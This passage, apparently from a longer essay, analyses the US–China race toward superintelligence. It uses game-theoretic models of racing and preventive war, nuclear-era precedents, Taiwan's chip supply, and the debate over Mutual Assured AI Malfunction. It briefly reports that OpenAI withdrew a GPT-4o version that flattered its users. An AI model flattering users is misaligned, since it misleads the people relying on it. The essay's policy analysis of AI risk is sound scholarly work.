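| 30% | 6 | 1 | −6 | −2.5 |

A state that races alone expects 10(1 − d) − 20d. When disaster is unlikely, this is more than 6, so racing is the better choice whatever the rival does. Both states therefore race and get 5 or less, although they could have had 6. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game that the mathematicians Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher developed at RAND in 1950.

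Once d passes about 13%, racing alone is worth less than 6, and a state that expects its rival to hold back prefers to hold back too. But a state that expects its rival to race will still race, because holding back would leave it with the same risk of disaster and no chance of winning. The prisoner's dilemma has become a problem of assurance, in which both states want mutual restraint but each has to believe that the other will hold back. Katzke and Futerman call this a trust dilemma and think it describes superintelligence better than a prisoner's dilemma does.

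A state can do better by holding back even if it isn't certain that its rival will too. If d is 20%, it needs to see more than a two-thirds chance that the rival will hold back. That required chance falls to 41% if d is 30% and rises to about 89% if d is 15%. Katzke and Futerman conclude that checks on an agreement could be far from perfect and still work. That holds when both sides see the danger as large, but much less so when they put it near the 13% threshold.

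The threshold also depends on how bad the disaster is. If it were no worse than losing the race, a state would be tempted to race alone whenever d was below 40%. If it gave both states a payoff of −100, the threshold would fall to just under 4%.

Suppose two governments disagree about d, with one putting it at 5% and the other at 20%. The confident government expects a payoff of 8.5 if it races alone, so it races whatever its rival does. The worried government would prefer mutual restraint, but it knows its rival will race, so it races too. In this game, persuading only one government of the danger doesn't stop either from racing.

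The game also leaves out any danger added by a second racer, which seems too favorable to racing. If the risk of disaster is 20% with one state racing and more than 36% with two, a state does better to hold back even when its rival is racing.

### What published models add

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report, find the same two situations with a different set-up. One of two countries is certain to develop AGI. It gets A, and the other gets B, which is positive because the loser can use the technology too. A country that is careful while its rival accelerates has a chance x of being first, which is less than half. If either accelerates, both pay a cost c. The countries face a prisoner's dilemma when

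(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

and when c is larger, mutual restraint can hold. If A is 10, B is 2 and x is 0.3, the left-hand side is 1.6, so both countries race unless they put the cost of haste above that. Raising B to 6 halves the figure to 0.8. A country that expected to share in the benefits of its rival's AGI would therefore have less reason to race, even if its view of the danger stayed the same.

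In a second version, the countries keep investing until AGI arrives. Players who meet repeatedly can often deter cheating by threatening to cheat in return. But here the arrival of AGI ends the game, and nobody can punish a country that has already won. If p is the chance that AGI does not arrive in a given round, and each country sticks to one strategy throughout, restraint can hold when

((1 − p)/p) × [(0.5 − x)(A − B) − c] < C − F

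where C is what a country earns each round while both are careful, and F is what it would earn by accelerating alone. Suppose that the part in square brackets is 0.6. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round, careful development has to pay only about 0.07 more per round than acceleration. If the chance is 80%, it has to pay 2.4 more. Restraint is thus easier to arrange while AGI still seems distant. Careful development may not pay more at all, though, since AI companies win customers by releasing better models sooner.

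Root (2026) is more pessimistic in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*. His model of the United States and China begins with a single round in which mutual cooperation would bring the most economic growth, but both sides sabotage each other. Wonder weapons, repeated rounds and the option of a pre-emptive strike each make the rivalry worse. Since repetition can undermine restraint in Root's model but support it in the model by Abraham and colleagues, the prospect of Washington and Beijing dealing with each other for years is little reason on its own to expect restraint. Cooperation becomes possible when Root adds dangers that build up over time, such as misuse and loss of control.

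*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) presents the most hopeful model. Two of the researchers belong to the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. The team assumes a 15% risk of catastrophe if the winner raced and none if it was careful, and measures the harm of a catastrophe relative to the value of a safe victory.

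Suppose two rivals are evenly matched, the winner takes everything, and both have a good idea of what it takes to succeed. The formulas of Roussel and colleagues then imply that both race if a catastrophe would be less than about 1.6 times as bad as a safe victory would be good. If it would be more than about 8.9 times as bad, each holds back regardless of what the other does. Between those figures, they face the assurance problem.

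In this model, a state can benefit from restraint even when its rival races, because the danger depends on how careful the winner was. A careful state may still win, and its victory is safe. In the simpler game above, one reckless state endangers everyone. That assumption seems more realistic if the loser keeps developing AI after the race is over, a possibility that Roussel and colleagues leave for future work. They also describe restraint as a moratorium, but a state that "pauses" in their model can still build superintelligence first, so their results support careful development more than a ban.

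Aschenbrenner is right that a lead gives a state room to be cautious, but its rival may use that caution to catch up. In the model, a state with an 88% chance of winning when both sides behave alike will hold back, even against a racing rival, once a catastrophe would be more than about 1.4 times as bad as a safe victory would be good. Its rival keeps racing until that ratio reaches about 3.6, because the leader's caution raises the rival's chance of winning from 12% to 38%.

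Nobody knows the true values of these numbers. Roussel and colleagues base their 15% on surveys in which 38% to 51% of researchers saw at least a 10% chance of extremely bad outcomes from AI. Experts therefore fall on both sides of the 13% threshold in the simpler game, so a government that wanted to race could easily find experts to support it.

### Is it safer to go fast or slowly?

Most of these models treat haste as the source of the danger, but Sarah Kreps is more worried about the uncertain years before AGI. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, she compares those years to the early nuclear age. Between 1945 and 1962, the United States and the Soviet Union were deeply uncertain about each other and had repeated crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. A quick transition to AGI might shorten the equivalent period for AI.

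Miles Brundage draws nearly the opposite lesson from the Cold War. The superpowers needed years to develop ideas about deterrence, hold talks between their armed forces and set up hotlines. AI could change the strategic situation within weeks or months, before anyone has built such safeguards.

He also points to the effects of competition on AI companies by 2025. Outside testers had a few days to a few weeks to examine a new model, whereas two years earlier companies had sometimes delayed a model's release for many months. OpenAI had to withdraw a version of GPT-4o that flattered its users. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each said in their safety policies that they might relax their safeguards if other companies did.

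Brundage expects the consequences to be worse once armed forces depend on the same technology. He fears a "flash war" between automated systems, a term taken from the 2010 stock market flash crash.

Kreps and Brundage disagree about whether rushing through the murky period would make war less likely, which depends on how much the hurry raises the yearly risk. If the period carries a 2% risk of war each year, the risk over 20 years is about 33%. Compressing the period into four years would cut the risk to about 8%, as Kreps hopes. But if the hurry raised the yearly risk to 10%, the risk over four years would be about 34%, and the states would have gained nothing. These figures are only illustrative, and they leave out accidents with the AI itself, which are a large part of Brundage's concern.

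The openness that Kreps assumes would come from published test results, disclosures about new models and signs of how much compute a rival is using. The collection's editors ask whether competition would make such openness less likely, and Anthropic's cuts to METR's public report suggest that it does. Progress has become both faster and harder to see, which favours Brundage's side of the argument.

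Openness can also encourage haste. Roussel and colleagues build on a 2016 model by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, in which knowing too much about a rival's progress leads developers to neglect safety. This is compatible with Kreps's argument, which is mainly about wars that begin in error. A government that sees a rival close behind is less likely to misjudge the rival's strength, but it has a new reason to skip precautions. Information about the rival's own precautions would help with both problems.

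### Why a rival's AI is hard to measure

Compute is the easiest part to see. Advanced chips come from a small number of firms, and large data centres take visible construction work and a lot of electricity. Brundage thinks governments can already make informed estimates of each other's compute, but he gives reasons why even exact estimates would not be enough. A country can run a data centre on another country's territory. The same machines can do many different things, and outsiders cannot easily tell what they are doing. Better algorithms also get more out of each chip. If one laboratory finds a way to train an equally good model with half the compute, its data centre can do the work of two of its rival's, though satellite images would show no change.

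Testing the models directly also has problems. Rendall and colleagues describe current assessments of AI capabilities as imprecise and often off target. Rankings also change fast. According to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026), the Chinese model Kimi K3 ranked third in the world in July 2026 but only ninth by mid-September, because American companies had released newer models. Someone who looked in July might have thought China had almost caught up. Neither ranking included unreleased models.

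Two governments could make honest estimates of China's position and still disagree if they used different measures. An official who counted chips would conclude that China was years behind, one who compared public models would say about half a year, and one who counted industrial robots might conclude that China was ahead.

Cyberattacks make the problem worse. Rendall and colleagues warn that a state could enter a confrontation without knowing that a rival had already broken into its systems. This is a severe form of Fearon's problem of private information, since the victim misjudges its own strength as well as its rival's.

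### Is China racing towards superintelligence?

China's leaders mostly talk about using AI. *Inside China's mind on AI* (VandeHei, 2026) describes officials who want AI throughout the economy in a form they can monitor and steer. Enikos, a Greek news site, relays a New York Times report that Xi Jinping puts practical applications ahead of AGI, partly because China's population is ageing and shrinking. By the same account, state-guided funds put more than $184 billion into Chinese AI companies between 2000 and 2023. American private investors put in $285 billion in 2025 alone.

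Rendall and colleagues add that China has not imposed the kind of secrecy that surrounded nuclear weapons programmes. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that people associated with the United States have created almost all of the narrative that China is racing to superintelligence.

Chinese companies are harder to fit into this account. Eddie Wu, the chief executive of Alibaba, has announced a plan to reach superintelligence, backed by more than $53 billion of investment. *China races against US for AI's holy grail* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese developers are also pursuing self-improving AI. More recently, according to the post *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), the AI company Zhipu has said it wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist has called self-improvement "a very plain idea". In the post, jacquesthibs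 has the impression that these companies take AGI seriously but not yet superintelligence.

The Chinese government does not intend to fall behind. In September 2026, Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, called AI the main battleground of China's rivalry with the United States, according to Mint's *China also thinks AI could kill us* (2026). Some Chinese engineers told Mint that an existential threat seemed remote because their models still trailed American ones.

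China's restraint in the race to build advanced AI is weak evidence of its intentions, because it is short of chips. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* attributes Chinese developers' focus on other kinds of progress both to limits on the industry and to government policy. A country that wanted to race but lacked the chips would behave much like one that preferred to use AI in factories and hospitals. Beijing's choices as its chip supply improves will be better evidence.

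Some official Chinese statements also suggest that Beijing sees a shared danger. In 2025, China's internet regulator warned that AI might one day compete with humanity for control. In November 2026, an article in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theoretical journal, warned that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. According to jacquesthibs, Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy, called this the strongest language on the subject in such an authoritative outlet. The article did not call for slowing AI development, and some readers may take it as the journal's own view.

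### How Americans describe the contest

American leaders speak much more openly about winning. President Trump wrote in September 2026, "We are leading China, and all others, and will continue to do so." A month earlier Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had stressed the importance of actions that "slow geopolitical rivals". In 2024, Amodei wanted democracies to use AI to gain "robust military superiority" and looked forward to an "eternal 1991", a reference to the year the Soviet Union collapsed.

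Some of this may be sincere, but technology companies also benefit from the idea of a race, which gives them a convenient argument against regulation. Rendall and colleagues compare them to earlier groups that had privileged information and exaggerated foreign threats for their own ends. American policy has not always matched the language of a race for survival. The government has let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to China under certain conditions.

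Chinese leaders still have to interpret such statements. When Amodei called for a slowdown in September 2026, the Chinese newspaper *Global Times* said that he had a "hidden agenda", according to the Bulgarian outlet Vesti. His recommendations would have cut China off from advanced American hardware. Amodei says a larger lead would allow more time for safety work, but Chinese leaders would find it hard to distinguish this from a plan to keep China behind.

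Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November 2026, and Trump said the next day that they had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI. The Chinese record of the meeting adds little detail. In the game with a 20% chance of disaster, a state holds back only if it thinks its rival is more than two-thirds likely to do the same. If Trump's statement raised Beijing's estimate from 60% to 70%, holding back would become its better choice, but a few speeches about winning could push the estimate back below two-thirds.

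## Would a state attack a rival to stop it from pulling ahead?

A government that doubts its rival will hold back can race, or it can launch a preventive attack on the rival's AI programme while it still has the strength. Because of the commitment problem that Fearon describes, the rival could not avert such an attack with promises alone.

### How fast does power have to shift?

In a simple example, two states dispute a prize that yields 1 a year, such as the revenue of a territory. Both value next year's income at 0.9 of this year's, so the prize is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 and so on, which adds up to 10. The states are evenly matched today, but one is declining. Whoever wins a war keeps the prize for ever. If fighting costs the declining state C, war now is worth 5 − C to it, because it has an even chance of winning.

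The rising state can try to buy peace, but the most it can hand over this year is this year's income, which is 1. Next year its chance of winning will be p. From then on it will give the declining state only as much as that state could get by fighting, which is 10(1 − p) − C, or nothing if that figure is negative. The declining state therefore attacks when

5 − C > 1 + 0.9 × max(0, 10(1 − p) − C)

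If p is 0.55, this is never true, because one year of generous offers from the rival makes up for such a small loss of strength. If p is 0.6 or 0.9, the declining state attacks whenever C is below 4. If war costs it 4, the state could gain nothing by fighting next year, so its rival would no longer need to offer it anything.

The speed of the shift matters more here than its size. If the rising state's chance of winning went from 0.5 to 0.9 in steps of 0.05 a year, it could offer its rival enough to keep the peace in each of the eight years. If the same shift happened in one year, the rising state could not offer enough to a rival with a C below 4. METR's finding that Anthropic's models are improving almost twice as fast as before is some reason for concern, though it covers only one company's models, and national power changes only when industries and armies use them.

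The example also assumes that leaders will take a good offer. *AI takeoff and nuclear war*, an essay that applies Fearon's reasons for war to very fast AI progress, adds that national pride may stop them. Leaders may be very reluctant to trade away any sovereignty, even where global coordination requires it.

Between nuclear powers, C would probably be far above 4. Suppose a conventional war adds 1 to C and nuclear retaliation adds another 100, which is ten times the value of the whole prize. If r is the chance of retaliation, the expected value of C is 1 + 100r, and attacking makes sense only if r is below 3%. But leaders who thought a rival's superintelligence would end their country's independence might value the prize at 100 instead of 10. The limit on C would then rise to 40, and they would attack if r were below 39%. Nuclear weapons therefore make a preventive attack much less attractive,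 but they do not rule it out for leaders who expect to lose their country's independence by waiting.

### What would tempt leaders most?

In a RAND working paper, *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) examine three scenarios in which AGI might lead to a preventive war. They judge the probability of war to be low in absolute terms, and they keep that conclusion in the retitled version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*.

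In Burdette and Demelash's framework, the risk of such an attack depends on how leaders judge four things: what kind of power shift to expect, how well an attack would work, what their own state would lose by attacking, and whether conflict with the rival was coming anyway. Conflict here includes excessive demands from a rival that has become stronger. Jack Clark (2025), a co-founder of Anthropic, quotes the four factors in *Import AI 430*.

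Whether a declining state attacks can depend on how it expects its rival to behave later, even when the balance of power is the same. If C is 3 and p is 0.9, war now is worth 2 to the declining state. Peace is worth only 1 if the state expects its rival to take everything afterwards. If it expects to keep a fifth of the prize, peace is worth 1 + 0.9 × 2, or 2.8, and it has no reason to attack. Delaney, in *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, therefore thinks the best way to reduce the risk is to find a way for states to promise credibly not to misuse superintelligence, though he admits that this is very difficult.

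Burdette and Demelash think a state is more likely to go to war to keep a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. The same arithmetic suggests a possible reason. A state with AGI might have a 90% chance of winning a war today and expect that to fall to 50% once its rival caught up. It would attack whenever C was below 8. That limit is twice the one for a state that starts with even odds, because the state with AGI has more to lose by waiting. This is a problem for the argument for racing, since the winner would have the strongest reason to attack. But the winner would attack only if it also thought it could avoid nuclear retaliation, and Fearon gives good reasons to doubt that it would think so.

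In July 2025, Burdette, Karl Mueller, Jim Mitre and Lily Hoak took up the wider question of whether AI could cause a war in *Six Ways AI Could Cause the Next Big War, and Why It Probably Won't*, an article for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. Mueller cites it in his chapter for the collection by Kreps and colleagues, where he argues that AI will lead to war only if it gives leaders a new motive to use force, such as fear or overconfidence, and deterrence then fails. Discussions of AI and war often concentrate on the motive, although leaders have always had plenty of motives and wars between states have still been rare, especially in the past 80 years.

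### What states did about rivals' nuclear programmes

Nuclear programmes are the closest precedent. Several governments have watched an enemy get closer to building a weapon that would change the balance of power between them, and had to decide whether to attack first.

| Programme | What its opponents did | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, 1945–49 | The United States did not attack | First nuclear test in 1949 |
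| China, 1963–64 | The United States studied an attack and decided against it | First nuclear test in 1964 |
| Iraq, 1981 | Israel bombed the Osirak reactor | Iraq worked on a bomb in secret |
| North Korea, 1994 | The United States prepared to strike, then negotiated | A freeze for several years, then a first test in 2006 |
| Syria, 2007 | Israel bombed a reactor | Syria did not rebuild it |
| Iran, 2025 | Israel and the United States bombed enrichment sites | War again in 2026 |

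In these best-known cases, which are not a complete count, states attacked only rivals without nuclear weapons. Iraq, Syria and Iran had none when Israel or the United States bombed them. The United States did not attack China in 1964, although China could not yet have retaliated with nuclear weapons either. The closest parallel to today's rivalry came in 1969, when China had a small nuclear arsenal. Soviet officials asked Americans how they would react to an attack on it, but the Soviet Union did not go ahead with one.

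Attacks on nuclear programmes have had varied effects. Syria had a single reactor, and losing it ended the project. After an Israeli attack, Iraq turned to enriching uranium at hidden sites, and the historian Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer argues that the attack made Saddam Hussein more determined to get a bomb. In the 1991 Gulf War, American bombers missed facilities that inspectors found afterwards. After the 2025 attack on Iran, officials disagreed about whether it had set the programme back by months or years. An earlier cyberattack, Stuxnet, wrecked about 1,000 of Iran's centrifuges, which Iran then replaced.

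An AI programme is more like Iraq's nuclear programme after 1981 than like Syria's. A company can copy a trained model to another building in hours. Most of its data centres also have ordinary commercial uses, so the few that matter are harder to identify than a reactor in the desert. Both points weaken the case for attacking.

On the other hand, a short delay could matter more in AI. If China is about six months behind, as the Institute for Progress estimates, an attack that set American companies back a year could put China ahead. The gain might be smaller, because Chinese companies would have less to copy.

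### Would nuclear-armed rivals take the risk?

Rendall and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that a state would attack. The United States and China both have nuclear weapons, and it is hard to imagine either starting a war over activity that looks harmless, such as training a computer model. An attack might also fail to eliminate the rival's programme. Finally, superintelligence is still only theoretical, and policymakers are likely to dismiss it as science fiction.

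The number of targets is a serious obstacle to such an attack. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* argues that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Even a fairly successful attack might achieve little. If China destroyed three-quarters of American training compute and lost none of its own, the United States would still have about four times as much as China, down from about 16 times.

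American planners would face a different problem, because nearly a quarter of China's compute is in machines its companies rent abroad. Washington can cut off some of that access with trade rules, which is much safer than bombing third countries.

Disbelief in superintelligence is a weaker protection, and it may not last. The Chinese Communist Party's theoretical journal has already warned about an intelligence explosion. But a state that believes superintelligence is possible would still be far from deciding to attack. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* separates the question of whether China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone had superintelligence from the question of whether China would then act to prevent it. If there were a 50% chance that China would expect this, and a 50% chance that it would act if it did, the overall chance of action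 would be 25%.

In reply, Rendall and colleagues point to the Cuban missile crisis, when the United States risked nuclear war to stop the Soviet Union from gaining an advantage. John F. Kennedy reportedly put the odds of war between one in three and even. Those odds are far above the 3% limit in the example and close to the 39% limit for leaders who think their country's independence is at stake.

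The Cuban missile crisis is good evidence that leaders will accept nuclear risk, but weaker evidence that they would bomb data centres. Kennedy rejected advice to attack the missile sites. He chose a naval blockade, which left the next move to Khrushchev, and privately agreed to remove American missiles from Turkey. The rough equivalent for AI would be an ultimatum or an attempt to cut off a rival's supply of chips. Kennedy also had photographs of the missiles, while a leader today might not have such clear evidence of a rival's AI progress.

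A government worried about AI would seldom have such clear evidence. Rendall and colleagues think an attack would be especially likely if a rival's leading AI systems were plainly going through an intelligence explosion. But the recent acceleration at Anthropic is clear only from models the company has not released. *Promoting Stability* adds that there is no obvious point in AI progress at which to attack, and that intelligence on a rival's progress would probably be too unreliable to justify a war.

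A state with spies good enough to see an intelligence explosion from inside might also be able to steal the model. Mueller thinks China might prefer theft to an attack. Its leaders could let American companies win the race, steal the results, and put the technology to better use. They might also doubt that Washington could control an AGI that a private company built.

*Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS, advises the United States to prepare to steal or reverse-engineer AGI if China builds it first. Theft is less provocative than bombing and gives the thief something useful, so I expect both governments would try it well before they considered an air strike.

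### Attacks short of war

A state could attack a rival without using missiles. Mueller counts cyberattacks, sabotage and even assassination as preventive attacks, and the targets could include power lines, chip factories and researchers as well as data centres.

These covert methods are cheaper, and a government that expects to stay hidden fears retaliation less. But Mueller points out that the attacks easiest to hide may also do the least damage. Stuxnet, for example, stayed secret for a time and did real harm to Iran's nuclear programme, but the programme recovered.

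Retaliation in kind may not deter such attacks either. If both sides wreck each other's AI programmes, the one that was behind loses less. Mueller and two RAND colleagues compare this to trading a rook for the opponent's queen in chess. The leading state would therefore have to threaten something worse than damage to AI facilities, but more severe threats are harder to believe. Some strategists want to make such threats a standing form of deterrence.

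Small attacks could still lead to a large war. A country that discovered sabotage in one data centre would not know how many others the attacker had reached, or whether the attacker was also inside its military networks. It might prepare for war, and the attacker would then see those preparations without being sure what had caused them.

### Fear of an advantage that may never come

Mueller argues that the actual rate of progress towards AGI matters less for deterrence than what decision-makers expect. In the formula, p is always someone's forecast of the rival's future strength.

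In this calculation, leaders have less reason to attack if they are unsure whether the rival will pull ahead. Suppose they think the rival's chance of winning will either jump to 0.9 next year or stay where it is, with no further change after that. If they are certain of the jump, they attack when C is below 4. If they think the chance of a jump is 50%, the limit falls to about 3.2, and at 20% it is about 1.4. At 10%, they do not attack, however low C is.

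RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general* summarizes a 2025 paper that draws on earlier power shifts and the spread of nuclear weapons. It concludes that uncertainty about what AGI will do might make the pressure for preventive action especially strong, but might also discourage leaders from taking great risks while they cannot tell how large or how near the danger is.

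Clark concludes that the danger of conflict probably depends on whether leaders believe in very powerful AI, so advisers who explain how much AI may change could make an attack more likely. He writes that most people would still call it crazy to keep leaders uninformed, but he does not think this fully answers the problem. I think leaders will hear the most dramatic claims about AI anyway, mostly from companies, so an adviser who keeps quiet gives up the chance to explain the limits, such as the years it takes an army to adopt new technology. These limits also make an attack look unnecessary.

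Desperate leaders may go to war even when they expect to lose. Mueller's example is Japan, which attacked the United States in 1941 although many of its leaders doubted that they could win a long war. An American oil embargo was steadily weakening Japan, and its leaders thought waiting would be worse. In the formula, a state that has a 30% chance of winning now and expects a 10% chance next year will attack if C is below 2. Mueller finds it plausible that Chinese leaders would feel similarly desperate if they faced a decisive defeat in the race to AGI.

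A dispute in the late summer of 2026 showed how such beliefs can spread. The CNAS report recommended that officials rehearse a scenario in which China nears AGI, to work out when and how the United States could intervene. Its lead author, Jacob Stokes, discussed sabotage and cyberattacks, which he thought might not provoke large-scale retaliation. According to TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI*, he also listed missiles and bombs as the last and most dangerous option.

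*Military strikes on China's data centers?*, a commentary in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, called talk of such strikes indistinguishable from terrorism. It stressed the think tank's ties to the US government and warned that some of its ideas could become policy.

Much of the CNAS report argues for caution, and it is not a government plan. It says that AGI would not automatically bring geopolitical dominance, because a state would first have to turn it into wealth, weapons and influence, and might fail. That gives states less reason to launch the attacks that the report wants officials to study. But a Chinese planner who reads only about the bombing option may decide that the United States is more dangerous than he had thought. If China then protects its data centres, American officials may suspect that it is hiding something.

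### Taiwan

Rendall and colleagues think an AI race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to end in war. The island, which China claims and the United States might defend, produces a large share of the world's advanced chips. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, manufactures most of the AI chips that Nvidia designs. The most durable part of the American lead therefore depends heavily on factories within range of Chinese missiles.

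China could interrupt that supply with a blockade, without attacking American territory. It would also lose less than other countries would, because American rules already stop it from buying the best chips. But a blockade would be a poor way to halt an intelligence explosion. The United States would keep the chips it already had, and its researchers could go on improving the software. At the production rates Epoch AI estimates for 2026, Huawei would need about 26 years to make as much computing power as Nvidia makes in one. Huawei's output is growing, but a blockade would still take years to close the gap.

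AI seems more likely to affect the timing of a war that began for older reasons, and it could do so even if neither side believed in superintelligence. If Chinese leaders meant to take Taiwan by force, and agreed with Fearon that mobile launchers and submarines could eventually make the island defensible again, they would have a reason to attack before that happened. American leaders might also intervene sooner if they feared that China would capture Taiwan's chip factories.

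Once a war over Taiwan had started, AI programmes would lose much of their protection. Mueller notes that either country might then attack the other's AI industry to force concessions or weaken it militarily and economically. In the example, a state for which war costs 6 would never start one to stop a rival's AI, but if it was already fighting and attacking its rival's data centres added only 1 to the cost, it might well do so.

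In March 2026, during its war with the United States and Israel, Iran attacked Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. TechRadar reports that the attacks knocked some American military capabilities offline.

Attacking data centres in China or the United States would be far more dangerous, because the attacker would be striking the homeland of a nuclear power. The attacker might want only to slow AI research. But if the same computers also processed satellite images or missile warnings for the armed forces, the country under attack could mistake their loss for the start of a nuclear first strike.

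## Could threats of sabotage keep AI rivals at peace?

In March 2025, three Americans proposed in *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) that the threat of such attacks could help keep the peace. They call the idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. Under MAIM, a state that tries to gain sole control of superintelligence should expect its rivals to sabotage the project before it succeeds, which should discourage it from trying. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit. Eric Schmidt ran Google for ten years, and Alexandr Wang was then chief executive of Scale AI, which prepares data for training AI.

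The name recalls mutual assured destruction, or MAD, in which two nuclear powers can each destroy the other even after absorbing an attack. The idea of threatening data centres also predates MAIM. In 2023, Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) called for an international moratorium on advanced AI and said its members should be willing to bomb a rogue data centre. He wanted force to uphold an agreement, whereas MAIM is supposed to work before any agreement exists.

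### What Hendrycks and colleagues proposed

The argument starts from two fears about a rival's superintelligence. A rival that controls it could dominate every other state. If the rival loses control, the AI could threaten everyone, including the rival's own allies. Better safety research would ease only the second fear and might make the first worse, because an AI that reliably follows orders is a better weapon.

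Threatened states would respond in steps, starting with spying and covert interference, then moving to open cyberattacks, physical damage to AI facilities and finally threats against targets unrelated to AI. The early steps are supposed to give the rival a chance to stop.

Hendrycks and colleagues do not expect threats of sabotage alone to keep relations between AI rivals stable. They want governments to tell each other which projects would provoke them, and to learn to distinguish those projects from ordinary AI services. Companies would build large data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people. States would avoid protecting their projects so heavily that rivals lost hope of stopping them by limited means, and in time they would let each other inspect data centres.

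MAIM is the deterrence part of a broader strategy. It is meant to restrain rival states, which have large AI projects to lose. Terrorists have no such projects, so the strategy adds nonproliferation, or keeping advanced chips and dangerous AI capabilities out of their hands. The strategy also calls for competitiveness, or using AI to strengthen a country's economy and armed forces. A state that keeps up has less to fear from a rival's progress and less reason to sabotage the rival's projects.

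Competitiveness and deterrence can also conflict. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), by David Abecassis, points out that AI abilities tend to advance together. A model that is much better at ordinary programming will probably be better at AI research too, so a country could alarm its rivals just by trying to sell good software.

### Is MAIM like nuclear deterrence?

A threat deters best when the other side knows what will trigger it, expects it to work, and believes it will be left alone if it complies. Nuclear deterrence does fairly well on these points, and MAIM does worse on all of them.

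| What deterrence needs | Nuclear deterrence | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| A visible red line | A nuclear attack | Fully automated AI research, which arrives by degrees |
| Timely detection | Satellites and radar can see missiles in flight | Spies and indirect signs, such as new data centres |
| An attack that works | A few surviving weapons can destroy cities | Sabotage may only delay a project |
| A proportionate response | Each side suffers similar destruction | An attack on what may look like ordinary commercial research |
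| A promise to hold back | Neither side gains by punishing a rival that stays peaceful | A state gains from slowing its rival even if the rival complies |

In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney list seven conditions that made nuclear deterrence effective. They conclude that MAIM plainly lacks four of them, including clear attribution of attacks, and are unsure about the other three.

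In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and his colleague Adam Khoja (2025) argue that this is the wrong test, because MAD works by retaliation and MAIM works by pre-emption. In their view, a saboteur does not have to survive a first strike, and the risk of sabotage can discourage a project even if nobody could prove who was responsible. They add that MAIM only has to hold for some years, until states can move to an arrangement they can verify.

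This deals with some of the seven conditions, but pre-emption makes detection harder because a state has to act on a forecast, whereas a state that retaliates knows that an attack has happened. Hendrycks and Khoja offer American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme as a closer analogy, but Iran had no nuclear weapons to respond with.

### Where is the red line?

Hendrycks and colleagues propose drawing the line at an "intelligence recursion", in which a large fleet of AI systems designs the next generation without human researchers. Abecassis objects, as do Wildeford and Delaney, that a state could approach this line by "salami slicing", taking many small steps, none of which seems to justify an attack.

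The last steps toward full automation speed up research the most. Suppose AI does its share of the research almost instantly, and people do the rest at their usual speed. If AI does 80% of the work, the project runs five times as fast as before. At 90% it runs ten times as fast, and at 99% a hundred times. The final steps look small from outside, but most of the acceleration comes before or just as research becomes fully automated.

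Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a threat can be vague and still work. American generals have suggested that a severe enough cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and rivals seem unwilling to test how severe it would have to be. Mild sabotage could also show a rival where the line is. But Wildeford and Delaney use nearly the same American threat as an argument against MAIM, because China would have to worry that sabotaging American AI by cyberattack could bring a nuclear response. Both readings seem right, since the example shows that vague threats can deter, but this one deters the sabotage that MAIM depends on.

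MIRI suggests moving the line much earlier, to the making of advanced chips or the concentration of compute in data centres. Outsiders can see these more easily, and rivals would have more time to respond if a state crossed the line. But an early line would also stop much useful AI. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that states could agree on earlier lines with wider safety margins, so part of this dispute is about how much useful AI to give up for a more visible line.

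### Would anyone notice in time?

In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), the political scientist Jason Ross Arnold makes the fullest case that threats of sabotage might not keep AI rivals at peace. Chips and data centres are visible, but better algorithms are harder to see and may matter as much. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior American officials with R1, a strong model it had developed far more cheaply than comparable American ones.

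Mistakes in either direction could be disastrous. The United States might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service, mistake this for a race to superintelligence and begin sabotaging it. Or it might miss a new type of model and fail to act until it was too late. Each government would also know that the other might attack by mistake, which would give both a reason to attack first.

False alarms become more likely as the number of laboratories grows. Arnold counts at least a dozen in the United States that develop frontier models. If Chinese intelligence had a 2% chance each year of wrongly concluding that a given laboratory had automated its research, and the mistakes were independent, its chance of raising at least one false alarm across 12 laboratories would be more than 20% a year.

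In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a RAND commentary published within days of the proposal, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) raise misperception as a central objection. They warn of "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in which each side watches the other almost to the point of paranoia.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that these dangers come from the pursuit of superintelligence, with or without MAIM. They argue that states will spy on each other's AI and prepare to disrupt it anyway, so it is better to agree on steps and signals beforehand. They are probably right about the spying. But MAIM does add pressure to attack, because a government that has publicly promised to attack at a certain point will find it harder to hold off and keep watching when the evidence is unclear.

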